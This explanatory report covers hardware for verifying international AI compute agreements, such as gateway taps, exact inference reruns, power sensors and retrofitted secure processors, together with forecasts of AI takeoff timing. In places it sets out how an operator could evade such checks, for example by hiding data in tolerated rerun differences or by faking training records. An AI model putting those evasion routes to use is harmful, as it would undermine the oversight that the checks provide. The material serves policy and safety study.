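Inspectors could count installed chips, and confirm that some are switched off, almost as soon as a state let them in. Checking what running chips compute is harder because it requires devices that attach to a data center's cables or power supply, and the ones described publicly are mostly designs and pilot projects. These devices are still worth developing because chips already in service would stay usable long after verifiable chips went on sale.

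### Declare, record, rerun

Most retrofit proposals have the same outline. A data center's operator declares what its chips have done. Devices outside the chips record evidence that the operator can't change later, and a verification cluster reruns samples of the declared work to check whether they match the evidence. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits mostly agreed on this outline at a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute. They wanted a scheme that great powers could use without trusting each other's chips.

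The two sides would share control of the verification cluster. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies the computers and guards them against tampering, while the operator controls what leaves the building. The cluster receives the operator's models and customer data but releases very little information.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a long contract:

1. The request reaches the data center in encrypted form. A server at the edge decrypts it and passes it inward through a recording device.
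2. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Nobody can reconstruct the request from the hash, so the device can safely send it to the verifier, who notes the time.
3. A server with eight H100s processes the request alongside others. The operator logs which model and software it used.
4. The answer leaves through the same device, which hashes it too. The operator stores the request, the answer and the log.
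5. Weeks later, the verifier picks this hash at random, and the operator has to deliver the stored data to the verification cluster.
6. The cluster confirms that the data produce the same hash, reruns the job and compares the answers. It reports only whether they match.

If the operator lied about which model it ran, the rerun gives a different output. A match shows that the operator reported this job truthfully, but not that the chips did nothing else that day, so the verifier also needs evidence about undeclared work.

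### Recording what enters and leaves

The recording device in this example is a network tap, called a gateway device, on the link between a data center and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for one.

To prevent the operator from smuggling out the results of secret work in ordinary traffic, the gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The operator also needs assurance that the verifier isn't using the gateway to steal data. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose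 the result. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Most of the parts exist. Engineers have built devices that clean up traffic in this way at 100 gigabits a second, a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data center. But Cankaya and colleagues ran their own system only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. They also think the design would scale to clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and that storing the traffic for later checks would add little to a data center's costs. These estimates don't include the time for red-teaming or mass production.

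A gateway makes it hard to get the results of a banned training run out of the building, but it doesn't detect the run. Cankaya and colleagues argue that nearly all useful results are too large to get out through the tiny leaks that would remain. That is convincing for a stolen model, which might take up a terabyte, but less so if the secret model does research inside the data center, because a better training algorithm might fit in a few kilobytes. The design also assumes that guards and inspectors have closed every other route out, including radio signals and people carrying storage drives.

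The largest leak through the gateway is in the AI's own answers. If an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the worst case is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

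enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### Why reruns have to match exactly

Two runs of the same job can give different results even if nobody cheats, because computers round the result of each calculation. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Then (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together.

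Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these differences are mostly predictable. Two common inference programs, run without special settings, produced results identical to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same, even on chips in different cloud companies' data centers. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

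To repeat a job exactly, the verifier needs to know:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights of the model;
- how the operator divided the model among chips;
- the software versions, including any custom code;
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

Usually only the last of these varies from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per step. In the experiments, the content of the other requests never affected the result, so a verifier could rerun one customer's job without seeing anyone else's.

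Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary server processors. A verifier using such a program would not need to own the operator's type of chip or trust its maker. In a test on the attention layers of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real chip's. The program's results for the model's other main component also matched exactly, on four types of chip.

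Emulating a chip in this way is slow, but the verifier needs few samples. If 0.1 percent of an operator's records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^3,200), however many records there are. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and jobs that average 6,000 tokens, the reruns take

2 × 100 billion × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations.

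About three server processors could do that in a day if emulation added no extra work. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply the work by at least ten, so 30 processors is more realistic. With much longer jobs and ten times as many samples, the verifier would need a few thousand processors, which is still small compared with the data centers under inspection.

These results cover only part of what a compute agreement needs. The emulator works only for Nvidia chips, so someone would have to repeat the work for Huawei's. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Most leading models are of this kind. Cankaya found no obstacle in principle to supporting them.

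Cankaya did not test training, which is the larger gap. Training software more often adds numbers in the order they arrive, but developers can choose versions with a fixed order, and some already do because it makes their work easier to reproduce. The gap matters less if an agreement stops all large training runs, because nearly all the declared work would then be inference.

If some large training runs remain legal, the operator could save snapshots of the model during training, and the verifier could rerun the training between two neighboring snapshots. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might invent records of a run that never happened. To guard against this, the verifier could require the operator to use a random order for the training data and check each snapshot for memorization of the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tested these defenses only in a few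 experiments.

### Taps between chips

Taps inside the data center could detect a secret training run even if its results never left, because they would pick up the updates passing between the chips.

Taps on the links between chips in the same server would reveal the most. On an H100, these links carry 900 gigabytes a second and use Nvidia's proprietary technology, and Baker and colleagues think adding taps there would be very difficult. Links between servers would be more practical to tap, because they carry around 100 gigabytes a second, follow more open standards and use parts that technicians can swap. Taps there would miss work that stays inside one server, but they would pick up some of the traffic from a run on 10,000 chips, which has to use many servers.

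At 100 gigabytes a second, each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to save only a random sample of the data or analyze it as it passes.

Nobody yet knows how to tell from recorded samples of traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption makes this harder, because confidential computing, which Nvidia's location software depends on, can hide the traffic between chips from a tap. The operator could release the keys inside the verification cluster or switch the encryption off for normal work, but a company that fears spies would be reluctant to do either. Participants at the Berkeley workshop saw a possible conflict between taps and the strictest security standards for AI developers.

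States could limit the speed of these links instead of recording the traffic. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes such a cap as one way to hold back large training runs. A cap would be simpler than analyzing traffic, but it would also slow some permitted work and become less effective as developers got better at training over slow connections.

### Power sensors

A power meter on each server reveals much less about the operator's models than a tap does. It shows when the chips are active, and therefore how many chip-hours the operator has to explain. The verifier can then estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

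chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second are busy for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 10^25 operations. If the operator declares 7 × 10^24 operations, about 2.3 million chip-hours are unexplained.

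Utilization can range from below one percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the operator secretly achieves 50, the operator can finish the declared work in four-fifths of the time and use the remaining time for something else. In a fleet of a million chips, that frees the equivalent of 200,000 chips, and the banned run in the first section needs only 10,000.

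The verifier would need an error below one percent to rule out that run by accounting alone. That is probably unrealistic, because the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by one to two percent with the time of day.

Detailed power readings can also help identify the type of work, because different jobs draw power in different patterns. A verifier could record the patterns of approved jobs and look for any others, although an operator might learn to imitate the approved ones. Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chip are most useful early in an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, so less undeclared computing will be tolerable.

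### A secure processor beside the chips

A retrofitted flexHEG would do the checking next to the chips instead of in a separate building. In *Part II* of their flexHEG series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider the network card the most promising place for the secure processor. Everything a server exchanges with the rest of the cluster passes through this card, and the card can also read the AI chips' memory. Data-center owners can also replace the card. Amazon already uses its own cards in some of Nvidia's largest systems. A processor in a spare expansion slot would be easier to install, but the server's traffic would not pass through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

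The processors could jointly count the operations that went into a model. Each one would keep a separate count for every chip that has contributed to its data, and send those counts along with any data it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Separate counts give the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would include A's work twice and reach 5,000. For a million chips, the counts would take up only about 30 megabytes. A verifier could then check compliance with a limit such as 10^26 operations without seeing the model.

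Fitting the enclosure may be the harder job. It has to keep attackers out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each B200. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to fit than one around each chip, but parts would fail inside it more often, and an attacker who got in would reach more chips. IBM and another company sell small security devices in enclosures with the highest rating under a US government standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. For a first version, they recommend measures that reveal tampering, perhaps seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material.

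Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor and the checking software add up to 40 to 90 person-years, and they put the cost of a major project at $10 million to $100 million. Available funding has been near the low end of that range. Funders announced $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds, on top of the roughly $4 million granted in 2024. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites an estimate of two to four years for retrofitted parts, which is evidently theirs. If integration with modern hardware proved difficult, everyone would have to wait for chipmakers to build the system in.

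### The pilots

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots under way in the second half of 2026. Amodo is combining network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It compares the reruns using DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates small differences. Cankaya argues that such methods can limit but not eliminate what an operator hides in those differences, so exact matching would be a natural next step for the pilot.

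Lucid Computing, a startup, is running an adversarial testbed on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so the testbed should provide better evidence about security than a demonstration that a developer designs and judges itself. Amodo reports no results from either project.

| Equipment | What it could show | How far along it is | Main gap |
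|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway device | Fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves | Detailed design and software simulation | Doesn't detect work whose results stay inside |
| Taps between servers | Samples of the traffic between servers | Pilot work under way | No reliable way to prove that only declared work ran |
| Power sensors | Active chip-hours and the rough type of work | Ordinary meters exist, and analysis is at the research stage | Errors larger than a banned run |
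| FlexHEG | Operations behind each model, counted on site | Early prototype that measures power | Enclosure, software and integration |
| Verification cluster | Whether declared jobs really ran | Exact inference reruns in experiments, plus a pilot | Exact training reruns, and security that both states accept |

Participants at the Berkeley workshop thought small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could still be close to what a treaty would need. But these demonstrations can't show whether American and Chinese experts would accept each other's devices. The participants found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, and they thought the field was short of people and money everywhere.

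### How much work is installation?

Suppose there are 20 million chips, eight to a server, and each server needs one device that takes two technician-hours to fit. The work comes to

20,000,000 ÷ 8 × 2 = 5 million hours,

or 2,500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Five thousand technicians could finish in six months. That is roughly the number of physical chips at the end of 2025. At the pace of shipments in the last section, there would be more than 30 million a year later, and the job would take about 4,000 person-years.

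The two-hour figure is an assumption, and sealed enclosures would surely take longer. Baker and colleagues say that accurate monitoring may require one device for every chip. At two hours per device, installing them for 20 million chips would take 20,000 person-years. The lost computing would be minor in either case, because a server that is off for two hours loses only 0.02 percent of its computing time for the year.

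Making the devices could be harder than installing them. Factories would have to produce more than 200,000 devices a month to equip 2.5 million servers in a year, and engineers have not yet settled on a design.

Gateway devices would need much less work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token takes up about 200 bytes by the time it leaves the data center. If all 20 million chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, they would send out

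20,000,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 8 × 10^12 bytes per second,

which would fill 640 links of 100 gigabits. Real data centers have spare links, and every small site needs at least one, so suppose there are ten times as many. If each gateway takes two technicians a week to install, 6,400 of them would take about 260 person-years, roughly a tenth of the work of fitting a device to every server. The guards and physical inspections that gateways depend on would be extra.

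A sensible order would be to put gateways on the largest sites first, then add taps or sensors inside those sites. Once the devices existed, a few hundred technicians could cover nearly half of the world's AI computing power within months, starting with the sites Epoch AI has mapped.

### What inspectors could do without new devices

MIRI thinks inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology. The obstacle is that a state would have to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

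| Measure | What it can verify at once | Access it needs | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips are at declared sites | Entry to server rooms | Very little |
| Cameras and seals | That nobody has moved or opened the chips since the last visit | Permanent equipment on site and regular visits | Very little |
| Powering down | That particular chips are doing nothing | Control or monitoring of the power supply | All of it, for those chips |
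| Moving chips to monitored sites | That chips from small or scattered sites are in places inspectors can watch | Entry to both sites and oversight of transport | All of it during the move |
| Whistleblower programs | Possibly any violation, including hidden sites | Private contact with employees | None |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in the operator's account | Time with employees, on agreed questions | None |

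Inspectors can count installed servers quickly. If reading a server's label takes a minute, counting 2.5 million servers takes about 21 person-years. Labels can be false, so inspectors would also open a random sample of servers. Cameras and seals keep the count valid between visits. Data centers already use security cameras, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has tamper-evident ones. The host state can escort inspectors everywhere to limit spying, as states have done for decades in nuclear arms control.

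None of this shows what a running chip is computing. Until taps or reruns are ready, the only near-certain way to know that a chip isn't training a banned model is to switch it off. Inspectors can confirm that it stays off by sealing the power connection, pointing a camera at it and checking a meter. States don't have to switch off every chip. If a country with a million chips powered down the 200,000 at its smallest sites, it would lose a fifth of its computing power. Inspectors could then concentrate on the large sites that kept running, though they would still have only partial evidence about the work there.

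Owners could get some of that computing power back by moving the chips to monitored sites, as in the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. If the 200,000 chips are H100s, though, the new sites would need about 200 megawatts of spare power and cooling. Few data centers are likely to have that much, so the chips would have to wait in storage until new ones are built. Stored chips would at least be easy to inspect, because inspectors would only need to count the unplugged chips, seal the room and monitor it with a camera.

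Employees can report things that inspectors would never see, including a data center the state didn't declare. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a one percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent (1 − 0.99^287). With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. A government running a secret project would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

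Whistleblower programs can make reports of violations more likely by offering rewards, anonymity and regular private meetings between employees and verifiers. Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything but can't keep a false story consistent. Both methods become weaker as AI takes over research, because a secret training run then needs fewer people. Construction and maintenance workers would probably still know about a hidden data center, but they might not know what its chips were doing.

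## How long do modeled AI takeoffs last, and when do they start?

In published models, takeoffs last from several months to more than three years, and forecasters disagree even more about when one will start. In August 2026, three forecasters using the same model gave median dates from November 2027 to January 2030 for its first milestone. By November, all three expected a more advanced milestone to arrive in 2027.

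A takeoff's start date matters as well as its duration, because engineers who begin work on verification hardware now can use the years before the takeoff as well as the takeoff itself. Suppose a one-year takeoff starts in January 2030 and a three-year takeoff starts in January 2028. Both end in January 2031, but engineers who began in December 2026 would have about three years before the short takeoff and only about one before the long one.

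### How AI research could speed itself up

All the models contain a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI. But progress doesn't have to keep accelerating, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further one takes more work.

One number shows which effect is winning. Let b be the time AI takes to double its effect on research speed, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

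d × (1 − b^n) ÷ (1 − b) months,

or simply n × d if b is exactly one. If the first doubling takes three months:

| b | 5 doublings (32 times faster) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times faster) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 22 months | 6.5 years |

The values 0.7 and 1.2 come from two models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, used about 0.7. Its successor, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a median of 1.2 when only research taste improves, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The three-month starting point is only an illustration.

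The value of b depends partly on the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling the total research ever done makes AI more than twice as efficient, the same chips can run more than twice as many automated researchers, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If it makes AI less than twice as efficient, each doubling takes longer.

Computing power is another limit, because researchers test ideas by running experiments on AI chips, and automating the researchers doesn't add chips. Suppose a project spends 60 percent of its time on thinking and coding and 40 percent waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and coding instant, the project would go only 2.5 times faster. To make the whole project 1.7 times faster, AI would have to make the thinking and coding 3.2 times faster. Better research taste helps because it gets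 more out of each experiment.

Experiments and training also take time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, point out that training an AI from scratch takes months, so a better algorithm can't help with research until someone has trained a model that uses it. They think there are ways around both this delay and the shortage of computing power for experiments. Citing evidence on how research has improved algorithms so far, they also argue that the feedback from AI improving AI research could overcome diminishing returns.

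In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the training delay to the AI Futures Model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The delay may be fairly short in practice. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, though the company may have built some of them on earlier models instead of training them from scratch.

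### What the models measure

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. It estimated how much developers would have to increase effective compute to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency.

How many years it takes to cross that gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. A gap of a factor of 10,000 takes four years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or two years if AI speeds up research enough for it to grow a hundredfold a year.

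With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, would arrive in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with newer data moves its median arrival date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden of the research organization Forethought modeled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more computing power. They relied mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance, and converted the efficiency gains into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a better measure because it expects better taste to cause most of any explosion.

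The AI 2027 takeoff forecast used a simpler method. It listed a series of milestones, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next, and then shortened those times to allow for help from AI. For example, if a step would take humans ten years and AI makes research 20 times faster, the step takes six months.

The AI Futures Model simulates the whole process, including growth in computing power. It and its predecessor use these milestones:

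| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | Matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
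| Superintelligence | Further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### How long would it last?

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's contributors, summarizes the scenario as AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

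Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026 their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, which would stretch a one-year takeoff to between 1.1 and 1.4 years. These projections assume that progress stays at a fixed fraction of the predicted pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

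| Forecast | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| The same scenario at 65 percent of its pace, February 2026 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About 1.5 years |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |
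| Lifland's overall view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| A simple model by Davidson, used in a November 2026 forecast | AI as of November 2026 | Superintelligence | Around 1 year, if software alone can sustain the acceleration |

The AI Futures Model's median is therefore more than three years, while Lifland's is between one and three. He shortened the takeoff because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks AI companies with vast amounts of automated labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The remaining 40 percent of his probability covers slow takeoffs and cases in which progress stalls until developers get much more computing power.

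The modeled takeoffs start from different milestones, which affects how their lengths compare. A superhuman coder is a higher bar than an automated coder, so the same takeoff looks longer when counted from the automated coder. When the AI Futures Project counted from a superhuman coder, its new model gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 model's median. The software explosion that Davidson and Houlden studied starts later still, once AI has automated AI research, so its length excludes the time between automated coding and automated research.

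### When would it start?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier throughout 2026. The table shows the median dates that the project's two best-known forecasters gave for an automated coder, including the revision in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For August, it also shows each forecaster's 10th-to-90th-percentile range.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
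| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

Their colleague Brendan Halstead's median in August was January 2029. All three assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

In August they also published a simple way to calculate the date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The number of doublings still needed was

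log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2,

which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. His overall median of November 2027 also drew on AI companies' revenue and on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, although it thinks these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With an uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the date moves a year later, to about May 2029.

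The forecasters then revised their views sharply because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models. They estimated that the company's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

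Eighty percent of a 90 percent increase is 72 percent, so AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure, which puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a four percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

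All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their methods produce somewhat different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
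| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research keeps rising faster per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation keep rising | Late 2027 |
| The speedup that employees report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later when the forecasters also require the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because that implies slower growth between May and November.

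These methods are less independent than they look. METR's report was the largest influence on the new forecasts, and several of the methods use data from Anthropic or its employees. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusual, or METR overestimated it, most of the dates would move later.

Other observers also revised their forecasts, but not all went as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once made a well-known argument for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning is March 2028.

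Governments may not know when a takeoff has started. AI 2027 dates the arrival of its superhuman coder to when the leading company has it internally, which could be months before anyone else sees it. METR needed access to unreleased models to find that AI development was accelerating at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

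### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

A one-time doubling of research speed would make progress faster but not cause a takeoff, which requires AI's contribution to keep growing faster than research gets harder. METR found that the contribution had grown during the year and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in the bottleneck conclusion, and employees said AI still mostly assisted human researchers instead of working autonomously.

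The speedup is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. If AI caused 80 percent of that smaller acceleration, it would have contributed a factor of only 1.3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a contribution of 1.3 would have been within the range he expected.

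Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had its own doubts. The capability index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Outsiders can't settle these questions from the report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

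The employees' claims are weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the earlier example, even infinitely fast thinking and coding would have made the project only 2.5 times faster.

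Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer can grade them, while real work is messier.

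Naam and METR could both be right. An assistant that saves researchers a few hours every day can speed up a company without being able to finish a month-long project alone. But a superhuman AI researcher also has to handle long, messy projects, so Naam's evidence is a stronger objection to the 2027 dates than to METR's estimate of today's speedup. Naam's evidence doesn't directly contradict the findings about Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable data.

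A wider group of experts generally expected much later dates than the few forecasters who build takeoff models, at least before the recent progress. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations. The AI Futures Project doubts that most experts have thought much about such forecasts, because the survey's results depended heavily on whether respondents had to give the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

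### What the models leave out

Most of these models focus on software, but AI could also speed up the production of better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that even if software progress stalls, AI could set off an explosion by improving chip technology or by automating the whole chain from chip design to manufacturing. Either would probably start more gradually than a software-only explosion but could eventually become very fast. A software-only explosion would tend to concentrate power in one country or company, while one involving the whole supply chain would tend to spread it across many.

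The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks modeling data separately would delay the milestones a little, especially if developers can't rely on AI-generated data. The model also converts skill at AI research into general ability very roughly, so its dates for superintelligence are less reliable than its dates for coding.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* assumes no large catastrophes, no serious disruption to supply chains and no slowdown by governments or companies. A war that stopped production at the most advanced chip factories could delay the takeoff by years, although AI companies would still have the chips already in service.

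Modeling mistakes can change a forecast as much as new evidence does. With Lifland's settings, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while its successor predicted December 2031. About two of the five years' difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and one more from including the computing power needed to run experiments. Within a year, the evidence from Anthropic had moved the forecasts most of the way back toward the earlier date.

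The start date and the duration may also be linked. In the December 2025 model, doublings sped up at least as quickly as in AI 2027 in 17 percent of all simulations, but in about 35 percent of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. If the model is right, takeoffs that start early, and so leave the least time to prepare, are also more likely to be short. Kokotajlo isn't convinced, because companies would have far more computing power by the time a later takeoff began, which could make it extremely fast.

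## Would the hardware be ready before or during a takeoff?

If a one-year takeoff starts in 2027, engineers who begin in January could at best get retrofitted devices working partway through it, and new verifiable chips would come too late. Those chips would have time to spread only if the takeoff came later, lasted longer or was slowed down.

### The test

Hardware arrives in time for an agreement if

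start of work + lead time ≤ date by which the agreement has to bind.

The deadline for the hardware depends on what the states want to prevent. An agreement that covers the whole takeoff must be in force by the day the takeoff starts. If the states only want to stop the final steps to superintelligence, they have longer, but they still need the devices before the takeoff ends, because verifiers must catch a banned training run while it is under way. The run in the first section takes nine and a half months, so devices that start working on the last day of a one-year takeoff would miss any such run that began in the first ten weeks.

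Three illustrative takeoffs cover most of the range in the last section:

| Takeoff | Starts | Lasts | Ends | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | July 2027 | 1 year | July 2028 | The AI Futures forecasters' November view that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, with AI 2027's length |
| Medium | January 2029 | 2 years | January 2031 | Halstead's August median for an automated coder, with a length near Lifland's median |
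| Slow | January 2030 | 4 years | January 2034 | Lifland's August median, with a length close to the AI Futures Model's |

By November 2026, the forecasters who build these models expected something close to the fast case. Other observers thought it less likely, so the other two cases still matter.

### If work starts in January 2027

Software that uses the security features of existing chips might take six to 12 months to write and install in known data centers, if governments insisted on it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that retrofits would take one to three years and new chips two to five. If work started in January 2027, retrofits would be ready between January 2028 and January 2030, and new chips between January 2029 and January 2032. Ansari adds four years of deployment to CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development, which would mean mid-2032 to January 2035 from the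 same start date.

In the table, hardware ready on the day a takeoff starts counts as "before", and hardware ready on its last day counts as "after".

| Route | Ready | Fast takeoff | Medium takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | July 2027 to January 2028 | Before or during | Before | Before |
| Retrofits (MIRI) | January 2028 to January 2030 | During or after | Before or during | Before |
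| New chips (MIRI) | January 2029 to January 2032 | After | Before, during or after | Before or during |
| New chips (CNAS, via Ansari) | Mid-2032 to January 2035 | After | After | During or after |

The software row looks best but promises least, because software alone can't give rival states proof that either would accept.

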